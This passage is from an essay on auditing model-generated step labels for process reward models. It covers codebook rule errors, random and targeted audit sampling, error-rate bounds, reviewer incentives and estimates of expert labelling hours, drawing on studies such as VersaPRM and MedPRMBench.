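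Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, found a mistake of this kind in a published codebook for news reports of political violence in Pakistan. The definition of an assassination required a deliberately chosen victim, but a clarification applied the label whenever a body was found with bullet wounds or signs of torture. A Llama model using the codebook labelled 30 percent of the reports that belonged in the category "other" as assassinations. Tai and Li rewrote the definition of "other" and added the missing condition about the victim. On reports they had not used in the revision, the F1 for "other" rose from 0.429 to 0.535.

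A faulty rule for step labels can sound sensible. Suppose an expert knows that models often correct themselves and writes, "Do not mark a step wrong if a later step corrects it." Models would then label 36 − 6 = 32 as correct whenever the next line uses 30. But a PRM often has to score a step before the next one exists, so training it on these labels would teach it to accept bad subtraction. If the rule affected 3 percent of a million steps, it would produce 30,000 wrong labels.

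Disagreement between models would not reveal the problem. The rule is clear, so the models would apply it consistently and the vote entropy would fall.

A held-out set of expert labels can show whether revised rules are better than the old ones. Before anyone revises the rules, experts label a random set of solutions, and the team keeps these labels from the people and models that write the new rules. The labelling models then label the same solutions once with the old rules and once with the new. If the new rules are better, the labels made with them should match the experts' labels more often.

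Overall accuracy may hide a bad rule, because improvements elsewhere can cancel its effect. Looking at which labels changed is more informative than comparing totals. In a held-out set of 300 steps, the rule about later corrections would affect about nine. If those labels switched from right to wrong for the same reason, the pattern would be easy to notice, and an expert could trace it to the rule in minutes.

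In the tutoring study, expert approval did not ensure that revised entries improved accuracy. The experts edited and approved 12 entries, but when He and colleagues combined these with the initial versions of the others, accuracy on the held-out utterances fell from 53.4 to 52.0 percent. Without the held-out labels, they would not have known that the approved entries did not help.

The test should use the same model that will do the labelling. In a second codebook, which sorts politicians' statements about European summits, Tai and Li revised one entry to suit Google's Gemma model. The change raised Gemma's F1 for that category by 0.044 but lowered Llama's average over all categories by 0.035.

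Recurring errors can come from inconsistent reference labels as well as from faulty rules. Tai and Li read five to ten documents for each recurring error and changed a rule only if the same problem with its wording appeared in most of them. In one category, the reference labels were inconsistent. Near-identical reports of security forces destroying suspected militants' houses were sometimes labelled as attacks on civilians and sometimes as attacks on fighters. No rule could match both labels, so the researchers left that rule unchanged.

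Held-out labels also lose their value if a team keeps adjusting the rules until the score improves, because the rules start to fit the quirks of that set. Tai and Li guarded against this by choosing which entries to revise, and in what order, before looking at any held-out results.

An expert who believes a mistaken rule will probably follow it when labelling the held-out set, so the test will not reveal the mistake. The two tutoring experts supplied both the reasons behind the best codebook and the labels used to test it. That is reasonable for categories the experts define. For the correctness of a reasoning step, the held-out labels should come from a different expert who has not read the new rules.

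## VersaPRM: checking a random sample of machine labels

People can use held-out labels to compare labelling rules. They can also check a random sample of the finished machine labels, called an audit sample, to estimate how many are wrong. *VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes a small check of this kind. VersaPRM is a PRM for 14 subjects, including law, health and history, and a model supplied all of its multi-subject step labels.

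The questions come from MMLU-Pro, the ten-option test mentioned earlier. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 solutions to each of 5,750 questions, and 84,098 solutions remained after the team removed those that were too long or had no readable answer. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, then judged each solution using the correct answer and definitions of good, acceptable and bad steps. It identified the first bad step in 47,163 solutions and found none in the other 36,935.

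### What the check found

Zeng and colleagues drew 30 questions at random. For each one, they randomly picked one solution that the judge had passed and two that it had faulted, 90 in total. They reviewed the solutions themselves and name no subject specialists. They agreed with the judge on 25 of the 30 passed solutions (83 percent) and 42 of the 60 faulted ones (70 percent).

Faulted solutions made up two-thirds of the sample but only 56 percent of the dataset, so the two rates need weighting by their true shares:

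0.44 × 83% + 0.56 × 70% ≈ 76%

Zeng and colleagues put the accuracy of the machine labels at about 75 percent. By that estimate, at least 20,000 of the 84,098 solutions have a wrong label. They call this accuracy comparable to that of PRM800K, which they put at around 80 percent, but their source for that number is a GitHub discussion.

Some of the disagreements may be the reviewers' mistakes. For example, a computer scientist may have missed an error that the judge model detected in a legal argument.

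The team also tried a simpler prompt, without the step definitions or the correct answer. Agreement fell from 83 to 7 percent on the solutions that the judge had originally passed, and from 70 to 62 percent on those it had faulted. The first drop, from 25 matches in 30 to 2, is far too large to be chance, so even a tiny sample can reveal a badly flawed prompt. Because the team removed the definitions and the answer together, we can't tell which mattered more.

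VersaPRM was useful despite the wrong labels. Weighting the votes for each answer by VersaPRM's scores improved accuracy on law questions by 7.9 percent over plain voting, compared with 1.3 percent for Qwen's mathematics PRM. But Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, trained several kinds of reward model on the same data and found that an ordinary PRM did no better than an outcome reward model, which needs no step labels. The PRM had done better on mathematics, with PRM800K's human labels.

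Lee and colleagues attribute the PRMs' weakness partly to wrong labels and partly to long solutions, which give a PRM more chances to reject a sound step. When they randomly flipped labels in PRM800K, the ordinary PRM performed much worse. But relabelling the data with Gemini 2.0 Flash did not help the only type of PRM they tried it on, which writes a critique before its verdict, so it is unclear how much of the weakness comes from the labels.

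### How much a small sample can establish

If people agree with a share *p* of *n* independent labels, the usual 95 percent interval, which *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) applies to a medical judge, is

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p) / n)

This gives 70 to 97 percent for the solutions that VersaPRM's judge passed and 58 to 82 percent for those it faulted. Combining the two with the weights above gives 67 to 85 percent for the whole dataset, which means between 13,000 and 28,000 wrong labels.

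The formula breaks down when reviewers find no errors at all, because the interval shrinks to nothing. A different calculation works there. If the true error rate is *r*, the chance that *n* independent items are all correct is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives the highest error rate that remains reasonably compatible with a clean sample:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Items checked, no errors found | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
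|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If a check of *n* solutions finds no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is approximately 3/*n*. Finding no errors in 30 solutions would still have allowed for about 8,000 wrong labels in a dataset as large as VersaPRM's. The actual check did find errors, so this bound does not apply to it.

The size of the dataset hardly affects the upper bound on its error rate, as long as the sample is a small part of it. A random sample of 300 items with no errors supports nearly the same bound for a million labels as for 84,000.

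Independence between the sampled items matters more, because two solutions to the same question, or two steps of one solution, may share a misunderstanding, so checking the second gives a reviewer less information than checking the first. VersaPRM's faulted solutions came in pairs that answered the same question. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* reports agreement of 95.4 percent, plus or minus 0.7 points, on 3,864 judgements, but the judgements came from only 216 sessions, so the true uncertainty may be larger.

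Resampling whole solutions, rather than treating every step as independent, sometimes widens the interval only slightly. For *MedPRMBench* (2026), a set of medical solutions with step labels, two physicians independently reviewed 5,763 steps in 1,000 solutions. When the researchers resampled whole solutions, the interval for the physicians' agreement was about ±1.1 points. Treating every step as independent would have given ±0.9.

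### Thirty questions across fourteen subjects

VersaPRM's sample averaged about two questions per subject. If the subjects were equally common, each had an 11 percent chance of having no questions in the sample, so one or two subjects probably went unchecked.

Even a serious problem in one subject would barely change the overall error rate. If the judge mislabels 20 percent of solutions in thirteen subjects and 60 percent in law, the overall rate is 23 percent. A sample of 90 solutions is too small to distinguish that from 20 percent.

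Such differences do occur. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), two medical graduate students sorted 500 model answers into three kinds of failure without seeing the machine labels. Their labels matched the machine's on 94 percent of one kind, 82 percent of another and 71 percent of the third. The sample deliberately included extra borderline cases, so these rates need reweighting before they describe the full dataset. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of medical second opinions, concludes that developers should validate a judge separately on each criterion. A judge that recognises missing facts may still be poor at recognising unsafe treatment.

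The remedy is to draw a separate sample from each subject. Checking 30 solutions in each of VersaPRM's subjects would take 420 reviews and, if reviewers found no errors, would bound each subject's error rate at about 10 percent. Lowering that bound to 1 percent would take 4,200 reviews, also without an error.

### Why targeted review needs a random sample beside it

Most of the designs so far send people the items that models disagree on or are uncertain about. This finds the hard cases. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), experts agreed with one another on 93 percent of the texts where models also agreed, but on only 60 percent of those where models disagreed.

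But targeted review misses shared errors and confident errors. A random sample can catch them, because it gives every label some chance of review.

*Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) shows how checking only disputed items can miss mistakes. A judge graded 128,613 answers to medical questions about images, and a program separately compared each answer with the key. The two agreed on 97.9 percent. One of the researchers, who was not a clinician, reviewed 150 of the 2,682 disagreements and sided with the judge in 91.3 percent of them. At that rate, the judge's mistakes among the disagreements amount to 0.18 percent of all answers. This figure excludes any answers that the judge and the program both graded wrongly.

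That figure assumes that the judge and the program were never both wrong on the same answer. This is fairly safe for short answers checked against a key, but it would not be for reasoning steps. If 1 percent of the agreed labels were wrong, the error rate would be about 1.2 percent, more than six times the published figure. Ruling this out would have required reviewing a random sample of about 300 agreed answers and finding no errors, which would bound the error rate among agreed labels at 1 percent.

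### Combining targeted and random review

A team does not have to choose between the two kinds of review, provided that every item has a known, non-zero chance of selection. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, give a general estimator for the average of some quantity over a dataset:

estimate = (1/N) Σ [ fᵢ + (Yᵢ − fᵢ) ξᵢ / πᵢ ]

Here *N* is the number of items, fᵢ is a model's prediction for item *i*, Yᵢ is the reviewer's value, and πᵢ is the chance of review. ξᵢ is 1 if someone reviews the item and 0 otherwise. An item with a 2 percent chance of review is reviewed one time in fifty on average, and its correction is then multiplied by fifty. This makes the estimate right on average even if the model's predictions are poor.

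To estimate how many machine labels are wrong, Yᵢ can be 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, with a starting guess of 0 for every item. The formula then reduces to a weighted count of the errors that reviewers find:

error rate = (1/N) × the sum of 1/πᵢ over the reviewed labels that are wrong

Suppose a model labels 10,000 solutions and is uncertain about 1,000 of them. Experts review a random 20 percent of the uncertain group and 2 percent of the confident group.

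| Group | Solutions | Reviewed | Errors found | Each error counts as | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | 1,000 | 200 | 60 | 5 | 300 |
| Confident | 9,000 | 180 | 9 | 50 | 450 |

The estimated error rate is 750 in 10,000, or 7.5 percent. Dividing 69 errors by 380 reviews would give 18 percent, which is too high because difficult items are overrepresented in the sample. If the experts had reviewed only the uncertain group, they would have known of about 300 errors and missed the larger number in the confident group.

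The drawback is a wide interval, from about 4.5 to 10.5 percent. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the nine errors found among the confident solutions, because each error counts as fifty in the estimate. If the experts had reviewed only one confident solution in a thousand, a single error among them would have added ten percentage points to the estimate.

Zrnic and Candès show that a label's best chance of review is proportional to the typical size of the model's error. With right-or-wrong labels and a starting guess of 0, that is the square root of the chance that the label is wrong. In the example, an uncertain label is six times as likely to be wrong as a confident one (30 percent against 5), so it should have only about 2.4 times the chance of review. The experts gave it ten times the chance, which is good for finding errors to correct but fairly poor for measuring the error rate.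 With the same 380 reviews, checking about 80 uncertain solutions and 300 confident ones would have cut the margin from about 3.0 to 2.5 points.

In practice nobody knows these error rates beforehand, and a model can be confidently wrong. Zrnic and Candès therefore mix the uncertainty-based chance with a uniform one:

π = (1 − τ) × uncertainty-based chance + τ × uniform chance

They use τ = 0.5 by default when the model keeps learning during the review, so half the expected reviews go to items regardless of the model's confidence. Ma and Candès (2026) warn in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* that the approach can still be brittle when the uncertainty estimates are noisy, and they learn a smoother selection rule from the data. That warning applies to step labels, because uncertainty only weakly identified a judge's mistakes on PRM800K.

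### How closely model labels match experts' labels

Published comparisons give a rough idea of what an audit might find in each field. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models the experts' guidelines and 200 items from each of five datasets. The table shows the best accuracy any of four general models reached with any prompting method.

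| Field | What the labels describe | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | Relations between entities in financial documents | 69.5% |
| Finance | Tone of central-bank statements | 71.5% |
| Law | Clauses in contracts | 86.5% |
| Law | The function of sections in court decisions | 47.5% |
| Biomedicine | Parts of research abstracts | 79.5% |

The gap between the two legal tasks is wider than any gap between fields, so a single accuracy figure for law is not very useful. These models, which include GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are now old. Two early reasoning models were only slightly better in most of the tests. When Tseng and colleagues let three models discuss their labels, accuracy rose modestly but agreement became nearly perfect, so a filter based on disagreement would have almost nothing to flag.

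Studies from 2026 use newer judges, though many measure how well they grade answers instead of steps. Medicine has the most evidence. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 13 studies and found agreement with experts between 66 and 96 percent, with a median of 83 percent. In one of those studies, the judge matched at least one expert 83 percent of the time but matched the majority of experts only 51 percent of the time. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.65 between medical experts and a DeepSeek judge on open exam questions.

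*Breaking Failure Cascades* (2026) found that GPT-5-mini and one medical student agreed on 84.8 percent of 355 medical reasoning steps. The two physicians in *MedPRMBench* agreed on 84.7 percent of the steps they both marked. The similar rates suggest that even a very good judge could hardly agree with a single medical reviewer on much more than 85 percent of steps. They don't show that GPT-5-mini is as good as a physician, because the steps and marking schemes differed.

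Agreement between models and experts looks weaker in law. In *LegalScope* (2026), two practising Chinese lawyers and a model scored the same answers. The model's scores closely matched the lawyers' on public exam questions. On real cases, the correlation was 0.70 for each system's average score but only 0.31 for individual answers. Such a model can rank systems fairly well and still produce poor training labels, because a PRM learns from each label separately.

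Other legal checks are small. Four legal experts reviewed 50 cases for *AppellateGen* (2026) and reached a kappa of 0.45 with the judge on its one categorical label. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) found at best fair agreement between models and an expert, but used only 30 documents, which it says offer "only directional insight". In *Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier* (2026), models labelling privacy policies were 81.3 percent accurate on passages where three law students all agreed, and 57.7 percent accurate where the students disagreed.

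The evidence from finance is limited. In *AnalysisBank* (2026), a model judge and two people classified 277 claims from financial reports. The judge's kappa was 0.41 with one person and 0.47 with the other, close to the 0.50 between the two people, but the paper does not say whether these two people were finance experts.

Per-step agreement rates can also make a model look like a better judge than it is. About 90 percent of the steps in VersaPRM's dataset are labeled "correct", so a judge that approved every step would match about 90 percent of the labels.

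### When the reviewer sees the machine's label

All of these estimates rely on the reviewer being right. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) found that people annotating medical text for factual errors missed, on their first pass, both major and minor errors that adjudicators later confirmed. Adding a model judge's findings brought more real errors to the adjudicators' attention, which is a reason to show reviewers what the model found. However, reviewers might then accept the model's label without checking it.

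In *AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), three human annotators classified steps from AI agents' work by function, such as planning, reasoning or verification, but did not judge whether the steps were correct. They labeled 60 steps without seeing the machine's label. For another 60, they could see it and either accept it or choose a different one.

| Average agreement | Machine label hidden | Machine label visible |
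|---|---|---|
| Machine with the human majority | 90.9% | 73.2% |
| Machine with each annotator | 76.0% | 67.2% |
| Annotators with one another | 63.2% | 67.7% |

Comparing the two columns cannot show how visible labels affect reviewers, because the columns cover different steps. If visible labels had swayed the annotators, agreement with the machine should have been higher in the second column. It was lower, but the machine may have done worse on that set of steps.

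The same doubt applies to *MedPRMBench*. Both physicians saw the same proposed labels, and a label stood if a physician accepted it, so some of their agreement may come from the shared proposals.

A reviewer may also have little reason to disagree with a good model. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, analyse this mathematically. The model mislabels a share *p* of items, and a reviewer who makes effort *e* catches a wrong label with probability q(e). The share of correct labels after review is

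1 − p(1 − q(e))

A reviewer who accepts every label is still right about a share 1 − p of them, where p is the model's error rate. If the model is wrong 1 percent of the time, a reviewer paid for accuracy can earn 99 percent of the maximum without reading anything.

In the paper's simplest case, a reviewer's effort *e* ranges from 0 to 1, equals the chance of catching an error, and costs the reviewer *e*²/2. If each correct label earns a payment *R* and the model is wrong with probability *p*, the reviewer's best choice is *e* = *Rp*. An effort of 0.8 therefore requires a payment of 3.2 per correct label if the model is wrong 25 percent of the time, and 80 if it is wrong 1 percent of the time. Yin and colleagues prove that even under more elaborate schemes, the cost of sustaining effort grows without limit as the model improves, as long as pay depends only on observed accuracy.

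They solve this by planting wrong labels and paying the reviewer a bonus for each one corrected. If a share ρ of items has a planted error and the bonus is *b*, the reviewer's optimal effort in the same simple case is e = ρb, which does not depend on how good the model is. With errors planted in 10 percent of items, a bonus of 8 produces an effort of 0.8 at an average cost of 0.64 per item.

The control problems that OpenAI mixed into its labellers' work served a similar purpose. Reviewers could ignore the scheme if planted errors were easy to recognise, so Yin and colleagues suggest reusing real mistakes that people had already corrected. They tested the idea only in simulations that assumed a formula for reviewers' effort. Experts also have motives besides pay, such as professional pride, and the people who checked VersaPRM's labels were its own developers.

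Planted errors can also help correct the audit's estimate for wrong labels that reviewers miss. Yin and colleagues extend the weighted estimator by dividing each correction by the chance that the reviewer catches a wrong label, and they leave the planted items out of the count. They assume this chance is known, but a team could estimate it from the share of planted errors that reviewers correct. If the experts in the earlier example caught 80 percent of the planted errors, the estimated error rate would rise from 7.5 to 9.4 percent. This estimate would still be too low if the model's real mistakes were harder to notice than the planted ones.

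## How many expert hours these designs save

Audits also take expert time, so a design's savings depend on all the expert hours it still needs. Developers of training pipelines rarely publish those hours. Benchmarks are a better source because their makers usually have people label every solution, and some report how long the labeling took.

### What it costs to label everything

For *LSR-Ben*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had people find the first error in model-written solutions to science and logic problems. In a pilot, a labeller took about 10 minutes per solution. Three people labelled every solution, and the team discarded about 15 percent of the solutions, many because no two labellers agreed. At the pilot's rate, labelling the benchmark's 3,595 solutions and the discarded ones took roughly 2,100 hours, or 35 minutes per solution kept. This estimate excludes the extra rounds in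 which labellers who disagreed read one another's reasons and could change their minds.

These labellers were fairly cheap, each earning $2 per solution. Those who worked on science had a bachelor's degree in the subject, and those who worked on logic had a bachelor's degree in any subject.

Olympiad proofs take far longer. *Hard2Verify* reports an average of 90 minutes to grade a solution and 63 to review it, with the longest taking up to four hours. For 200 solutions that comes to 510 hours, which matches the published total of more than 500, so the 63 minutes presumably covers all three rounds of review. The work took this long even though the annotators could use the internet, mathematical software and language models.

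In *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning*, Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues (2025) report that annotating each answer to a question about US civil procedure took 30 to 60 minutes, although the answers averaged only four or five steps before the conclusion. The annotators were four students, not lawyers, who could consult textbook explanations. They also sorted each error into a category, which ordinary step labeling does not require.

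The next table applies these rates to 10,000 solutions.

| Source | Labellers | Time per solution | Hours for 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Three graduates | 3 × 10 minutes | 5,000 |
| Pandit and colleagues | Mostly mathematicians with advanced degrees | 153 minutes | 25,500 |
| Mishra and colleagues | Students | 30–60 minutes | 5,000–10,000 |

### Adding up the expert hours

A pipeline that escalates some solutions and audits others needs this many expert hours:

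H = S + E × t₁ + A × t₂

*S* is the time spent on setup, such as writing guidelines and training labellers. *E* is the number of escalated solutions and *A* the number audited, while t₁ and t₂ are the hours needed for each escalated and each audited solution, respectively. Labelling all *N* solutions takes N × t hours plus its own setup time, where *t* is the average number of hours per solution.

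If one expert needs an average of 10 minutes per solution, labelling 10,000 solutions takes 1,667 hours. If two automatic methods disagree on 18 percent of them, the rate in the invented example in the section on Qwen's filter, the expert reviews those 1,800 solutions in 300 hours. Auditing 300 of the rest takes another 50 hours. The total, ignoring setup, is 350 hours, a saving of 79 percent.

Disputed solutions are probably harder than average, though. If each takes 20 minutes, they take 600 hours, which raises the total to 650 hours and cuts the saving to 61 percent.

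In that second case, labelling everything would still take the expert 1,667 hours, because the disputed solutions would take just as long without the pipeline. They make up 18 percent of the solutions and 36 percent of the work, so the other 8,200 must average 7.8 minutes each. The pipeline saves the expert time that the undisputed solutions would have taken, minus the time for the audit and setup.

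The saving depends heavily on the dispute rate. Qwen's two methods disagreed on 60 percent of solutions. At 10 minutes each, escalating that share would take 1,050 hours, including the audit, and save 37 percent. At 15 minutes each, it would save only 7 percent. A team with that many disputes would have to escalate some and discard the rest.

The savings also depend on whether a dispute rate refers to steps or to solutions. If 18 percent of steps were disputed, independently of one another, 86 percent of ten-step solutions would contain at least one disputed step and need an expert.

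These designs save a smaller share of expert hours on small datasets, because the audit stays about the same size. With only 1,000 solutions, experts spend more time on the 300 audited solutions than on the 180 escalated ones, and the saving falls from 79 to 52 percent. With 100,000 solutions, it rises to 82 percent.

Setup time can be negligible or very large. In the tutoring study by He and colleagues, the best procedure took each of the two experts 2.8 hours, which would add less than six hours to the total. But those experts already knew the task from a project that had taken them about 300 hours each. If the 10,000 solutions required the same preparation, the total would rise from 350 to 950 hours and the saving would fall to 43 percent. This estimate is pessimistic because the experts spent much of the 300 hours labelling.

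The comparison must assume the same number of experts per solution for escalation as for full labelling. If three experts each spend 20 minutes on every disputed solution, the disputes alone take 1,800 hours, more than one expert would need to label everything. But three experts would need 5,000 hours to label everything, so escalation still saves 61 percent of that time.

Some projects add hours by using escalation to improve labels that people have already supplied. For *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark built from recordings of AI agents using computers, three graduate students labelled each recording and more experienced researchers settled their disagreements. The work took roughly 800 hours, including a second check of the hardest cases.

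The total should also include expert time spent on labels that are later discarded. *MedPRMBench* accepted a physician's correction only if at least two of three models supported it, and dropped 1,600 of its 14,982 candidates for failing this test. If two physicians had each spent 10 minutes on every dropped candidate, about 530 hours of work would have been lost. This rule is nearly the reverse of escalation, because it lets the models overrule the experts.

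### Saving more hours can leave more errors

A low dispute rate saves expert time, but it can also mean that the two automatic methods make the same mistakes. The table below combines the worked example with the earlier error rates of 20 and 10 percent. It assumes that each solution has one label, either right or wrong, and that the expert settles every dispute correctly in 10 minutes.

| Both methods wrong | Expert hours | Saving | Wrong labels among those agreed | Errors expected in the audit of 300 |
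|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 483 | 71% | 200 | 8 |
| 6% | 350 | 79% | 600 | 22 |
| 10% | 217 | 87% | 1,000 | 33 |

The last row has the largest saving and five times as many wrong labels as the first. A team that looked only at hours would choose it. Only the audit would reveal the wrong labels, so cutting it to save 50 hours would be a mistake.

### Could experts settle disputes faster?

Experts may spend less time on escalated items if they see what the models found. In *Transforming Expert Knowledge into Scalable Ontology via Large Language Models* (2025), annotators reviewed 16 cases where a model had disagreed with their labels about whether a concept was required. When shown the model's reasons, they needed about one minute per case, mostly for reading.

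*Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026) reports a similar speed-up for special-education plans. Two experts corrected model-drafted annotations for 25 cases, taking an average of 2.8 minutes per case. The paper compares this with 30 minutes for starting from a blank form, a reduction of 90.5 percent. The 30-minute figure is round enough that it may be an estimate. The experts left 64 percent of the drafted fields unchanged and agreed with each other on every case in the three fields compared. They may have agreed because the cases were clear or because both followed the same draft.

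At one minute each, the 1,800 disputes in the worked example would take only 30 hours. I doubt experts could check reasoning steps that quickly, because they would often have to follow the argument up to the disputed step. Two to five minutes per step might be realistic for school mathematics when the model names a specific flaw, but nobody has published timings that would test this guess.

### The published savings compared

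The table below gathers the savings reported for the designs in earlier sections and adds the special-education study.

| Design | Reported saving | Unit saved | Who labelled | Baseline | Measured or simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K's selection rule | 2.6 times the efficiency | Labels | A large PRM standing in for people | Random solutions | Simulated |
| Qwen's filter | About 60% | Training examples | Models | Unfiltered data | Measured |
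| ActPRM | 50% | Machine labels | QwQ-32B | Labelling the whole pool | Measured |
| RLTHF | 93–94% | Human labels | Existing dataset labels, some reversed by a reward model | Human labels for every pair | Simulated |
| Tutoring codebook, He and colleagues | 2.8 hours instead of about 300 | Expert hours | Two education experts | Six months of work on the codebook | 2.8 hours measured, 300 recalled |
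| Special-education plans | 90.5% | Expert minutes | Two experts correcting a model's drafts | Blank forms at 30 minutes each | Assisted time measured, baseline unclear |

Skywork-Reward-V2 is absent because it had no fully labelled dataset for comparison. DeepSeekMath-V2 and VersaPRM are absent because they report no saving in expert time.

Only the last two rows count experts' time. Neither concerns the correctness of reasoning steps, and both have doubtful baselines.

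Experts would save a smaller share of time than of labels if the selected solutions took longer to read than average. If ActPRM's selected half took 1.5 times as long as the average solution, an expert would save 25 percent of the time instead of 50. PRM800K's 2.6-fold gain would disappear if a convincing wrong solution took 2.6 times as long to grade as a random one.

The percentages also describe different levels of quality, so ranking the designs by them would be meaningless. RLTHF's comparison measures how well a model performs after training, the tutoring study measures agreement with experts, and the special-education figure measures only speed.

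### The missing comparison

The most useful study would have one group of experts label disputed reasoning steps and another label randomly chosen steps for the same number of hours, then compare the resulting PRMs. No published study appears to do this, although a short search of recent preprints could easily have missed one.

*OPV* (Wu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) is the closest example, and it collected more than 40,000 expert-labelled solutions. Its verifier checks each solution several times, and a program scores the solution by the share of checks that give the most common verdict. If three of eight checks put the first error at step 4 and no other verdict occurs more than twice, the score is 3/8. The verifier is least consistent on the solutions with the lowest scores.

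Experts spent 80 percent of the labelling budget on these inconsistent solutions. The other 20 percent went to randomly chosen solutions on which the verifier was consistent, so that it could learn from some of its confident mistakes. Three experts read each solution. The team kept the label if all three found no error, or if at least two marked errors within two steps of each other.

Wu and colleagues also reduced the experts' reading by having a model condense each solution to its essential steps. But condensing can introduce gaps in the logic of a sound solution. In a later check of another dataset, people reviewed 50 solutions that the verifier had flagged and found two such cases. That check used the original models' summaries, which were less careful than the ones prepared for the experts.

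The finished verifier gave the exact verdict on 71.9 percent of the solutions in the project's own benchmark, compared with 61.7 percent for the model it started from. This shows that the labels and the training were useful together, but the researchers trained no version on the same amount of randomly chosen data, so the result doesn't show whether choosing inconsistent solutions helped. They also counted labels instead of hours. If each reading took 10 minutes, three readers would have spent a total of 20,000 hours on 40,000 solutions, so even a modest gain from better selection would have been worth measuring.

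*MedPRMBench* shows that the differences in PRM quality might be small. It compares a PRM trained on physician-reviewed data with one trained on the same kind of data without the review. Review raised PRMScore, the average of the F1 scores for wrong and correct steps, from 84.8 to 86.5. The share of wrong steps that the PRM caught rose by 6.55 percentage points, and the share of correct solutions with a false alarm fell from 5.6 to 2.1 percent.

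That is the effect of reviewing everything rather than nothing. Two ways of choosing what to review would probably differ by less, perhaps by under a point of PRMScore. Repeated training runs with the same data varied by about 0.4 points, so an experiment would need several runs per method. It should also report missed errors and false alarms separately.

A practical version could work like this:

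1. Rollouts and a judge label the same 10,000 solutions.
2. Three groups of similarly qualified experts get 300 hours each. One group labels random solutions, one labels disputed solutions, and one spends 80 percent of its time on disputed solutions and 20 percent on agreed ones.
3. The experts work without seeing the machine labels or knowing why a solution was chosen, and software records the time spent on each one.
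4. The researchers train the same PRM several times on each group's labels, together with the machine labels on which both methods agreed. They also train one on those agreed labels alone.
5. Other experts label a separate random test set, which includes solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step.

Each group needs the same number of hours, because a comparison with equal numbers of labels would favour the disputed solutions by ignoring the extra time they take. With the times from the worked example, 300 hours would cover 1,800 random solutions but only 900 disputed ones. The mixed group would label about 720 disputed and 460 agreed solutions.

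If disputed solutions produced a better PRM than random ones, escalation would be worth the experts' time. If the mixed group did best, the errors both methods agree on would be important enough to justify looking for them. If the PRM trained without any expert labels did just as well, the experts' time would be better spent on the test set.

The three groups would need 900 hours. Having three experts each label all 500 test solutions, at 10 minutes per solution, would add 250 hours, so the whole experiment would take fewer expert hours than having one expert label the original 10,000.

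Researchers could first try a cheaper version with PRM800K, which already has human step labels and records how long each solution took to label. They could run rollouts and a judge on its solutions, find where the two disagree, and simulate each way of allocating expert hours without hiring anyone. The results would be only a rough guide, because OpenAI chose most of those solutions because a PRM had wrongly scored them highly, and the labellers could see the correct answers. But the test would show whether people take longer to label the solutions that models disagree on.
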